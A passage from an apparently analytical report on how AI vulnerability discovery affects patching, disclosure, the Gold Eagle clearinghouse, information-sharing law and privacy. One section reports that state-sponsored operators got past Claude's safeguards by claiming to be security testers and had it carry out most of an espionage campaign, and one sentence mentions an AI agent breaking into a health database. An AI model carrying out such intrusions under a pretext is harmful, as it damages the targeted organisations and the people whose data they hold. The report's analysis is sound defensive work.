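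Part of the gap between 5.7 and 12.7 per cent comes from what the researchers counted. People keep exploits private because they are valuable, and flaws that are hard to find are worth more. Bug hunters who work on Chrome, however, all search the same popular program for the same rewards. The length of time also matters, as Ablon pointed out when presenting the RAND findings at the Black Hat security conference. If outsiders found 5.7 per cent of the remaining flaws every year, they would find about a quarter of the flaws in five years.

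Herr and colleagues think their figure is too low. They could count a second finder only if that person reported the flaw before the vendor patched it, and criminals and spies do not report the flaws they find. None of these researchers measured the most important number here, the chance that an attacker finds a flaw that a defender has already found.

### When both sides use AI

Rescorla's low estimate depends on people finding flaws in roughly random order. A critic on a mailing list objected that the bugs he found were often ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that had not been studied enough.

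AI models strengthen the critic's point, because a defender and an attacker who run the same model on the same code with similar instructions will probably look in many of the same places. In 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently flagged code matching four of six flaws that the makers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed in one release. Six flaws in one program are too small a sample to prove much, but four out of six is far above any rate from 2017.

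Models also let attackers search for more flaws by making each search cheaper. If a program contains 10,000 flaws and attackers find 500 at random, each flaw has a 5 per cent chance of being found. If cheaper searches let them find 5,000, the chance rises to 50 per cent. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect the biggest change to be in software that hardly anyone used to attack, such as the code inside small devices and little-known web services. Building an exploit cost about as much for a product with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million, so attackers concentrated on popular products. An attacker who can run agents against thousands of targets at little cost makes money even if most attempts fail. Fixing a flaw in an obscure product used to be almost pointless, but it may now prevent an attack.

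Early access helps defenders more when attackers are likely to find the same flaws later, provided that defenders finish their repairs in time. Glasswing's members began searching with Mythos Preview in the spring. If attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in late August mostly found the same flaws, the members had up to five months to fix them first. The repairs did less good if different models tend to find different flaws, or if each new search of a large program finds different ones. IAPS points out that a secret flaw is also worth less to a hostile state when many others are likely to find it, although a state with enough computing power could train systems to find new ones on demand.

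### What changed at the Glasswing firms

The most detailed evidence on early access comes from Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London. He followed 13 Glasswing firms with access to Mythos Preview. Twelve were launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using its models, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. For each firm, he counted the flaws in its products that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026. He measured how much faster the Glasswing firms' counts grew than the Chinese firms' after the Glasswing firms got the model. The method assumes that both groups' counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

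The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to those of the Chinese firms. This was an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month, on top of the earlier 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow the most damage, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. AI finds memory errors most easily, because the program crashes and the crash confirms the error, but the increase extended well beyond them. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, rose about as much.

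Mosk tested the result in several ways. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison did not change it, though those firms had only ten recorded flaws between them in that period. Rerunning the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier showed no effect. The typical delay between reserving a flaw's catalogue number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which shows that the firms were not clearing out old reports.

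The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms that lacked access at the launch, and in that comparison the rise was only about 40 per cent. The comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined in June, so it leaves out the largest increases, which came later. Microsoft's monthly disclosures rose from about 100 before the launch to 178 in April and May and 592 from June to September. Oracle's rose from 28 to 719, though it was not an original partner.

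Some of the growth also began before the launch. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which Chinese firms could not use either. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump from that month, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63 per cent. This probably understates Mythos Preview's effect, since the calculation counts March as a month without it, although some partners were already using it then.

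The clearest sign that the model mattered is the rise in flaws found by the firms' own security teams. Before getting access, the average firm published about four such flaws a month. Afterwards, it published 32. This increase accounts for about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders also tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. Outsiders did not have Mythos Preview, so something else, perhaps better public models, must explain much of their contribution.

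Experienced outside researchers shifted to other companies' products after the launch. Mosk tracked 7,237 of them and found that those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it afterwards, and about two and a half times as many as before in the products of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to be active in any month. Early access for a few large companies may therefore have helped companies without it, because researchers who could no longer compete with the model turned to code it had not searched. The absolute numbers are small, however. A researcher who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' products reported about one fewer flaw in them every two years, and part of that drop may continue a decline that began in 2025.

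### A smaller share or fewer attacks

Mosk also checked whether attackers exploited the extra flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70 per cent.

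The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if nobody is better protected, because disclosing more flaws also lowers it. Suppose the 13 firms disclose 380 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6.5 of them, or 1.7 per cent. If the firms then disclose 630 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1 per cent.

Mosk concludes that this is what happened. The Glasswing firms had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. If the firms had been removing flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of zero-days should have fallen as well, but it did not. Mosk thinks it may be too early to see such a fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would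 be hard to distinguish from chance.

There is better evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers. An international association of incident responders publishes a daily estimate of each known flaw's chance of exploitation. The additional flaws scored about as high as earlier ones, so the expected number of attacks rose along with disclosures, but the actual number did not. The scores are imperfect, since in the early weeks they depend largely on the type of flaw and whether anyone has published code for exploiting it. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds compared with the large non-Chinese firms, so attackers had more code to use. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding targets. If he is right, the extra flaws could become more dangerous as AI gives attackers more capacity.

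These findings rest on few attacks, and Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive. He can rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall. Compared with the Chinese firms, the drop in the exploited share is statistically significant after one month but not after three. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, it is significant after three months but not after one. The Chinese comparison has especially little data, with eight exploited flaws against 59 at the Glasswing firms, partly because the first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after the flaw becomes public.

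Attackers could not download a model close to Mythos Preview until late August, so nearly all of Mosk's evidence comes from the months when defenders were ahead. During that time, publishing many more flaws did not lead to a wave of attacks on the largest software companies. Data on the months since should make it clearer whether the repairs prevented attacks.

### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

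Finding more flaws could overwhelm the people who fix them. Mosk looked for signs of this in records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, passes them to vendors and tracks how long each vendor takes to fix them. Mosk found no slowdown among the Glasswing firms and can rule out one of more than about 13 per cent. Mosk also found that the groups that package Linux for users still shipped fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day.

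Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, most of which were still undisclosed at the time. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month for all 13 firms. At that rate, 10,000 flaws would take 21 months to disclose, several times longer than the head start. The comparison is rough, because other Glasswing members also found some of the flaws and some are in open-source code.

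The backlog looks worst in open-source software. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported on the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more that had been sent to maintainers, the people who look after open-source software. This is compatible with Mosk's results, because the firms he studied are mostly rich companies with full-time security teams, while many maintainers are volunteers.

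A volunteer who receives a report has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is serious, change the code without breaking anything and release a new version. Hurrying is risky, since even before AI increased the volume of reports, nearly 5 per cent of open-source security fixes damaged the software and 7 per cent failed to fix the flaw completely. Anthropic's launch offer was mostly usage credits, which help members find flaws, and included far less money for open-source groups. Researchers who find a serious flaw in a project that pays no reward can earn more by selling it to a broker or a criminal than by reporting it. IAPS recommends copying a German public programme that pays researchers for finding flaws and maintainers for fixing them.

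OpenSSL is an example of how support can help developers find and fix flaws. In 2014 its developers had very little money to maintain software used for as much as two thirds of web traffic. After the Heartbleed flaw drew attention and funding to the project, the number of changes to the code tripled, and by the end of 2016 the developers had found and fixed 91 flaws. The rise in known flaws was a sign that people had started looking for them.

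The same caution applies to the totals for 2026. By mid-November, the public catalogue had added more than 100,000 flaws, over twice the total for all of 2025. The French technology site Clubic reported that VulnCheck attributed most of the rise to AI and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent. Because the total doubled, this means attackers exploited about twice as many flaws. Mosk found no such increase at the Glasswing firms, so much of the growth may be in products whose makers had less help, although better detection could also explain part of it.

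Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security, more than in any earlier full year. It credits language models for the volume. Microsoft combines fixes into larger updates, so most of its customers do not have to install 1,400 patches. But an administrator who cannot install everything at once has to decide what to install first, and the public information needed to decide has sometimes been late. NIST runs a database that records which products each flaw affects. On 10 September, Mosk found those details for only 71 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws published since June. By 28 October the figure was 93 per cent. The White House's new clearinghouse is meant to help rank flaws.

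AI can also do some of the repair work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge between 2023 and 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the teams access to models, an early case of government and developers working together on defence. DARPA planted flaws in the code to score the results. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. The average task cost about $152.

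AI models could already produce candidate patches at low cost in 2025, but someone who knows the software still has to check each one. A maintainer who receives 50 reports, each with a machine-written patch, has 50 changes to review. The models save maintainers the most time when they also supply one test that shows the flaw is real and another that shows the patch has removed it.

### Between the patch and its installation

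A patch shows attackers where the flaw is. For example, if the new version of a program checks the length of a message before storing it, attackers can infer that the old version accepts messages that are too long. An attacker can write such a message, test it on an unpatched copy and adjust it until it takes control of the program, then search the internet for machines that still run the old version.

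In Ablon and Bogart's data, turning a known flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. GLM-5.3 built one from a published Firefox fix in as little as 12 hours. Open-source projects are especially exposed because their code is public. A fix can appear in the code weeks or months before the project announces the flaw and users receive the new version, and anyone watching the code can start building an exploit immediately.

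The first days after a flaw is disclosed are the most dangerous. Rescorla cites earlier research in which the total number of attacks grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. By that rule, half of the attacks in the first four weeks happen in the first week, so a company that installs patches within a week avoids the other half. The research is more than 20 years old, and attackers who can write exploits in hours have probably made attacks peak even earlier.

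Faster installation also weakens Rescorla's objection to fixing flaws. The damage he expects after a flaw becomes public comes from attacks on people who have not installed the patch. If everyone installed it on the first day, that damage would be close to zero, and fixing the flaw would be worthwhile even if rediscovery were very rare. But if installation takes months, a defender who publishes 1,000 patches relies on attackers continuing to ignore most of them.

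Developers can speed up the installation of patches only in products they control. CISA already offers scanning that helps thousands of organisations find unpatched systems. It also publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, so that a small utility can fix those first. IAPS wants the government to guarantee funding for both.

IAPS warns that many power stations, water works and factories run old control systems whose makers may no longer issue fixes. A model can find a flaw in such a system as easily as in a new one. If no fix is available, publishing the flaw would mainly help attackers, and the owner's best protection is to keep attackers from reaching the system.

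## Sharing information about flaws, attacks and model abilities

If a factory control system has a flaw that nobody can patch, its owner needs a private warning and would also want to know whether attackers are using the flaw. The system's maker may know about the flaw and an intelligence agency may know about the attackers, while the owner knows about neither. The third premise of the argument for cooperation is that governments and AI developers each have information that the other lacks and would act on. How far this is true depends on the kind of information.

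| Information | Who tends to have it first | What defenders do with it | Danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of flaws | The finder, then the software's maker | Write and install patches | Attackers use the flaw before a patch is ready |
| Threat intelligence | Victims, security firms, intelligence agencies and AI developers | Block the attackers and look for earlier break-ins | Attackers learn that someone is watching them, or innocent people lose their privacy |
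| Warnings about model abilities | AI developers and government testers | Bring repairs forward and plan staffing | Rivals learn what is possible, or false alarms use up attention |

A flaw report should stay secret until the patch is ready and then be published. Threat intelligence goes out of date quickly, because attackers change their servers and accounts once they notice that these have been blocked. A warning about model abilities is the safest of the three to publish. For example, the warning "Models can now take over a small company network" gives a hospital reason to act quickly without explaining how to carry out the attack.

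### How a report passes through Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the United States launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in June. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* adds that open-source providers and infrastructure operators contribute, and that officials plan to use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws.

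Gold Eagle is meant to deal with duplicate reports of software flaws, a problem that AI has made much worse. If 20 companies scan the same open-source library with similar models and all find the same flaw, the library's volunteer maintainers receive 20 differently worded reports and have to work out that they all describe one mistake.

Officials have not always described the intake the same way. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that, at the launch, national cyber director Sean Cairncross described a new "intake portion", built with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and a separate hub for coordination. The hub is VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which CERT/CC has run since 2020. CyberScoop understood VINCE itself to be the intake.

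CISA explained Gold Eagle more clearly in August. Jamison (2026) writes in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws found by AI, merges duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. If a report meets CISA's requirements, a case is then opened in VINCE, where coordinators and software makers work together on a fix. People who find flaws by other means still report them directly to VINCE, and can do so anonymously.

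Somebody also has to decide which flaws to fix first. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies thinking of joining, notes that CISA and CERT/CC already share a ranking method that does not use scores. In CISA's version, an analyst asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control it would give, whether essential services depend on the product, and whether people could come to harm. The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from "track", which means patching on the normal schedule, to "act", which means fixing the flaw as soon as possible. An intelligence agency can sometimes answer the question about exploitation when nobody else can, so secret government information could help most at this step.

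Duplicate reports also help rank flaws, since a flaw that several defenders report within a week is a likely candidate for attackers to rediscover. A clearinghouse could also count duplicates to estimate how often people rediscover AI-found flaws.

Gold Eagle's results are harder to describe because the government has published so little about them. At the launch, the White House announced that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gave no numbers and named no participating companies. Two weeks later, K&L Gates could find no guidance on how to join, how officials would choose priorities or what confidentiality a company could expect. Cybersecurity Dive reported in mid-August that the programme's value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has worked on flaw disclosure for many years, told its reporter that the government should record a baseline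 immediately because otherwise nobody would ever know whether the programme had helped.

The system has also been changing. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* carries a notice that CISA would launch a successor platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and require all reports meant for CISA to go through it after 17 November. The notice does not describe how Gold Eagle connects to the new platform.

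### Who joins, and what the clearinghouse stores

Moussouris's main criticism is that coordination "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. In the example above, if 5 of the 20 companies join Gold Eagle, it merges their reports into one and the maintainers still receive 16 reports. If 10 join, they receive 11. The maintainers get most of the relief only when nearly everyone takes part. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, doubts that anyone who finds a flaw will think of the clearinghouse first. Moussouris considers it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

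Industry has also built its own clearinghouses. IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites and Chainguard has Athena. If each removes duplicates only from its own reports, a maintainer could hear about the same flaw from all three and from Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security firm Corridor, thinks the private sector is doing well and sees "no need for the government to step in". CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them.

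Stamos and Moussouris also object to the Treasury's leading role. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which may explain the choice, but researchers and software makers have spent decades building relationships with CERT/CC and CISA. Stamos would restaff CISA instead. CISA says it already helps run the clearinghouse.

Moussouris believes CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that software will analyse and rank reports before CERT/CC's staff see them. This should save them a lot of sorting, but it will help less with the slower work of persuading a reluctant software maker to fix a flaw or getting a dozen makers to publish on the same day.

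Delays also make the store of unpatched flaws a more tempting target, because flaws accumulate while they wait to be fixed. If 500 arrive every month and each takes three months to fix, a thief who breaks in finds 1,500 usable flaws, or 2,500 if a shortage of analysts adds two months to each fix. Moussouris asks why attackers would hack more than a thousand software projects when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

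Officials told The Record that they were building a way to share details of flaws with the people who need them without leaks. K&L Gates finds the choice of the Software Engineering Institute as host somewhat reassuring. The institute is a federally funded research centre, and companies can trust such centres with secrets because they are generally barred from competing with private firms. But the institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Pentagon, so a bank that sends in a report should ask who else can read it.

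Public bodies have a mixed record of protecting such systems. In early 2024 attackers broke into two of CISA's systems through flaws in a commercial product. In November 2026 the financial crimes bureau of the Treasury, the department in charge of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, took systems offline after a hack (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). There is no public sign that the intruders reached Gold Eagle.

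The critics are more hopeful about what happens once a patch exists. Lorenc says that telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it is "a really important role for the government". The clearinghouse could pass on patches that users have written for abandoned versions of a program, or tell a factory how to shield a machine that nobody can patch. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, expects small towns and utilities to benefit most, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. This seems right, because a large software maker already has people to sort its reports, while small organisations most often fall behind on installing patches.

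### The espionage campaign that Anthropic found

The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best example of threat intelligence that only an AI developer could have. In mid-September, its staff noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. They spent about ten days working out the extent of the activity, and closed accounts as they identified them. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

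The group had targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude searched for weak points, broke in and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that humans had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation. The operators got round Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences.

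That percentage measures the amount of work rather than its importance. Choosing a ministry as a target takes one decision, but searching its network may take thousands of requests. The model was also unreliable. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its supposedly secret discoveries were public information, so the operators had to check its results.

The group relied mostly on standard hacking tools that anyone can download. A victim that found traces of them could not have known that a model was running them, or that the group was also attacking about thirty other organisations. Anthropic could see both, at least while the group was using Claude.

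Anthropic told the authorities, some industry partners and, "where appropriate", the affected organisations. It did not publicly name the agencies or describe what they did with the information. The case therefore supports only half of the premise, because a developer had information that governments lacked, but outsiders cannot tell whether any agency acted on it.

Other defenders learned even less. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and others complained that the public report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic may have passed them on privately. A hospital that read the report in November learned that such attacks were possible, but not how to check whether it had suffered one.

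Developers will probably detect fewer such campaigns in future. GTG-1002 had to use Anthropic's service because no downloadable model was good enough. Attackers can now download a model that is, so defenders will again have to rely on victims, security firms and intelligence agencies for information.

### Warnings about what models can do

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies jointly warned that frontier models would endanger computer systems more than people had expected. They wrote, "Cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026).

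They were right about the timing, as Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about nine weeks later. On the earlier assumption that a software maker needs four weeks to find a flaw and six to fix it, a company that started work on the day of the warning would have released its patch a week after the weights came out, and customers would still have had to install it. A warning nine weeks ahead was more useful to organisations that could act at once, for instance by installing overdue patches or taking a forgotten server off the internet.

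Only the developers could have given an earlier warning, because they know what a model can do before anyone else. But they have reasons to withhold this information, since describing a new model's abilities shows rivals what to aim for. Developers that sell defensive tools also have a reason to exaggerate, because frightening announcements help sell those tools. Government testers can correct for this, and AISI publishes many of its results. Under the American scheme, however, the main test of cyber ability is classified, so a water company cannot use the score in its planning.

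Countries outside the main intelligence partnerships depend even more on what companies choose to tell them. In October 2026 Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others at a conference. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that he mainly asked for immediate transparency, so that governments know exactly what has happened as it happens, and said many other countries wanted the same. He also asked for early warning when incidents occur.

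Shanmugam was asking for information about incidents, not for forecasts of what the next model would be able to do. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health database. In a case like that, the developer may know what its model has done before the victim does, but it also has the most to lose from disclosing it. Singapore at least has a national command centre that could receive a warning. The centre was set up in 2024 to look for threats and coordinate the response to major incidents, and Singapore is strengthening it.

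### Why companies hold back

In 2003 the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published a model of why companies share less security information than would be good for them all. In their model, a company is less likely to suffer a breach when it spends more on security, or when another company spends more and shares what it learns.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Companies A and B would each lose $9 million in a breach. A spends *x* million dollars on security and B spends *y*. If B shares, half the benefit of its spending reaches A. A then chooses *x* to make its total expected cost as low as possible:

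9 ÷ (1 + *x* + *y*/2) + *x*

The first term is the expected loss from a breach and the second is A's own spending. If B does not share, the *y*/2 drops out. B faces the same choice.

| | A spends | A's total cost | B spends | B's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $2m | $5m | $2m | $5m |
| Both share | $1.33m | $4.33m | $1.33m | $4.33m |
| Only B shares | $1m | $4m | $2m | $5m |

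Both companies save $0.67 million if they share. But A does better if it takes B's information and gives nothing back, because B then has to spend more on its own security, which also benefits A. B gains nothing by sharing alone. Each company therefore has a reason to free ride, and if both do, neither shares and they are back in the first row.

In this example, the chance of a breach is one in three in every row. The companies benefit from sharing only by spending less. Gordon and colleagues showed more generally that companies spend less on security when they share information, and that breaches can then become rarer or more common, depending on how spending affects risk. This is a problem for the argument for cooperation, which is about harm rather than costs. A hospital that gets free warnings may spend the savings on better defences or on something else.

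Sharing also has costs that the table leaves out. If lawyers, staff time and the risk of a lawsuit cost each company more than $0.67 million, sharing is not worthwhile even when both keep to the agreement. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity lawyer warned in July that a bank which reports flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The bank's report could later serve as proof that it knew about a weakness before attackers used it.

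Security chiefs have in mind the case of SolarWinds, a software company that discovered in 2020 that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. The American government later identified the hackers as Russian. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its head of security over what they had told investors about its defences. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 and the commission dropped the rest in 2025, but by then the head of security had been a defendant for two years. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies that report problems voluntarily need clearer protection, especially while a flaw has no fix.

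A developer that reports an attack carried out with its model also risks its reputation, because the report reveals that its safeguards failed. Anthropic took that risk when it reported GTG-1002 and earned some credit for openness, but a company with worse safeguards might have more to hide. Antitrust law is another concern, because competitors who discuss which customers to block or when to release a patch can appear to be colluding.

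### The 2015 Act

Congress tried to lower these costs with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People often confuse the act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials but did not yet have that name when the act passed.

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures", which are ways of stopping one. If a company follows the Act's rules when it shares either with the federal government or another company, nobody can sue it for sharing, and the sharing does not count as an antitrust violation. The public cannot obtain the material through freedom-of-information requests, and the company keeps any legal privilege it had over the documents. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) also lists protection from regulatory enforcement.

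The Act's protections are not automatic. K&L Gates warns that a report sent to Gold Eagle through a university-run platform may not count as sharing with the federal government. The Act also excludes foreign governments from the bodies a company can share with, so a developer that gives Singapore the early warning it wants cannot rely on these protections. Outside researchers have even less security. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors not to charge people who look for flaws in good faith, but any administration can change that policy, and it does not stop a company from suing.

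Congress wrote the Act to last ten years. It expired on 30 September 2025, and lawmakers revived it on 12 November. The lapse covered most of the time between Anthropic's discovery of GTG-1002 and its public report, although there is no sign that it stopped the company from alerting the authorities. Since then Congress has extended the Act for short periods, with further brief lapses. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap spending bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that House leaders introduced another stopgap bill on 8 December, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again.

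Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the Act itself. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to attach a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes his demand to anger over the work that the agency CISA did on online content under President Biden. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill included the renewal but the Senate version did not. The prospects for a long renewal may improve in 2027, since Matishak expects Democrats to take over the committee under Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored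 a ten-year extension.

People disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. A senior White House official said at Gold Eagle's launch that without the Act the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term authority ended. He did think the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

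Both may be right. Companies that have shared data for years have contracts, habits and colleagues they trust, so they can manage for a few weeks without the law. But Gold Eagle has to attract companies that have never shared before, and their lawyers will notice that the protection may expire within days. Daniel would also like Congress to update the law's definitions to cover attacks on AI models, such as distillation, though he thinks the existing ones could already cover much of what AI requires.

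The Act does not prevent free riding, because a company that is safe from lawsuits can still take information without giving any. Private groups such as the Cyber Threat Alliance deal with this by requiring members to contribute. A public body cannot easily do the same, because the small hospitals and utilities that most need its warnings have the least information to share.

### How much companies used the government's earlier scheme

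The Act also required the government to build an automatic exchange for threat indicators. The exchange, called Automated Indicator Sharing, began in 2016, and CISA now runs it. A participant's computer sends in, say, the internet address of a server that is attacking it, and other participants' computers can block that address within minutes.

Companies used it much as Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn would have predicted. In mid-2018 Nextgov, which covers federal technology, reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving indicators but only six were contributing any. Legal protection had not persuaded the rest to contribute.

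The material was also of limited use. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general found in 2020 that participation had grown but that CISA had made little progress in improving the quality of the information it shared. A security team that receives an internet address with no explanation of who used it, or for what, is left unsure whether to block it. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

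The scheme may still have been useful despite the low count, since a single indicator can stop an attack on hundreds of networks. The fall shows how much the exchange depended on a few large contributors. Gold Eagle's reports could fall in the same way if most of them come from a handful of AI developers and one of those developers leaves.

CISA has had better results with warnings to particular victims. Security researchers sometimes notice that criminals have entered a network but have not yet locked its files for ransom. They tell CISA, which contacts the organisation. CISA gave more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. It has published no controlled comparison, so the number of attacks the warnings prevented is uncertain. But a hospital can see why a warning about intruders in its network today matters, without having to work out the relevance of a feed of thousands of addresses.

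This work depends on having enough staff. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been sending out fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding. Developers may have more to report just as the government becomes less able to pass it on.

### Privacy

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed the 2015 Act before Congress passed it. Senator Ron Wyden called it a surveillance bill. Before sharing, companies must remove only the personal information that they know at the time is not directly related to the threat. Homeland Security passes the material it receives to other agencies, including the NSA. Officials may use it for some purposes besides cyber defence, such as preventing a death or investigating identity fraud.

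In 2018 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that agencies had met the Act's privacy requirements when they shared threat information. This is mildly reassuring, but most of what companies sent was technical data, such as addresses and file fingerprints, which seldom reveals much about anyone.

The information AI developers hold is far more personal. Evidence of an attack on Claude is largely what somebody typed, and an account that looks suspicious may belong to a security researcher, a student or a company testing its own network. If a developer sends the whole conversation to an agency and is wrong about the account, it has handed over an innocent customer's work, possibly along with passwords and details of the customer's unrepaired security flaws. The 2015 Act would require the developer to remove only the personal details it knew to be irrelevant, and it may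 not know which details those are in a long conversation.

A developer can avoid much of this by sending less. To warn a bank, it needs to give only the target's name, the time of the attack and the weakness the attacker tried to use. An agency that wants the full conversation can ask a judge for a warrant, as it would for somebody's email. Getting a warrant is slower, but the developer can warn the bank in the meantime.

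## Resilience when an attack succeeds

Some attackers will break into systems whatever governments and developers do, because a warning can reach a bank too late and a patch fixes only one flaw. The fourth premise, that better defence reduces harm, therefore depends partly on limiting the damage attackers do once inside.

NIST defines cyber resilience as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. Prevention means only keeping the attacker out. An organisation can be good at one and bad at the other. If criminals encrypt a hospital's records and staff restore them from a backup within hours, the hospital has failed at prevention but shown resilience. A hospital that has never had a break-in may still be unable to recover from one if its only backup is on the network that an attacker would encrypt.

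If attackers shut down ten hospitals a year for 20 days each, patients lose 200 hospital-days of normal care. Better prevention that halves the number of successful attacks would cut the loss to 100 days. Recovering in five days instead would cut it to 50, even though just as many attacks succeed. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, faster recovery limits the harm whether attackers use stolen passwords, known flaws or undiscovered ones.

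However, recovery can't undo data theft. American health organisations reported 804 large breaches in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but the thief still has a copy, and criminals often threaten to publish what they steal. To limit that harm, a hospital has to keep less data or catch the intruder before the copying is finished.

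### From detection to replacement

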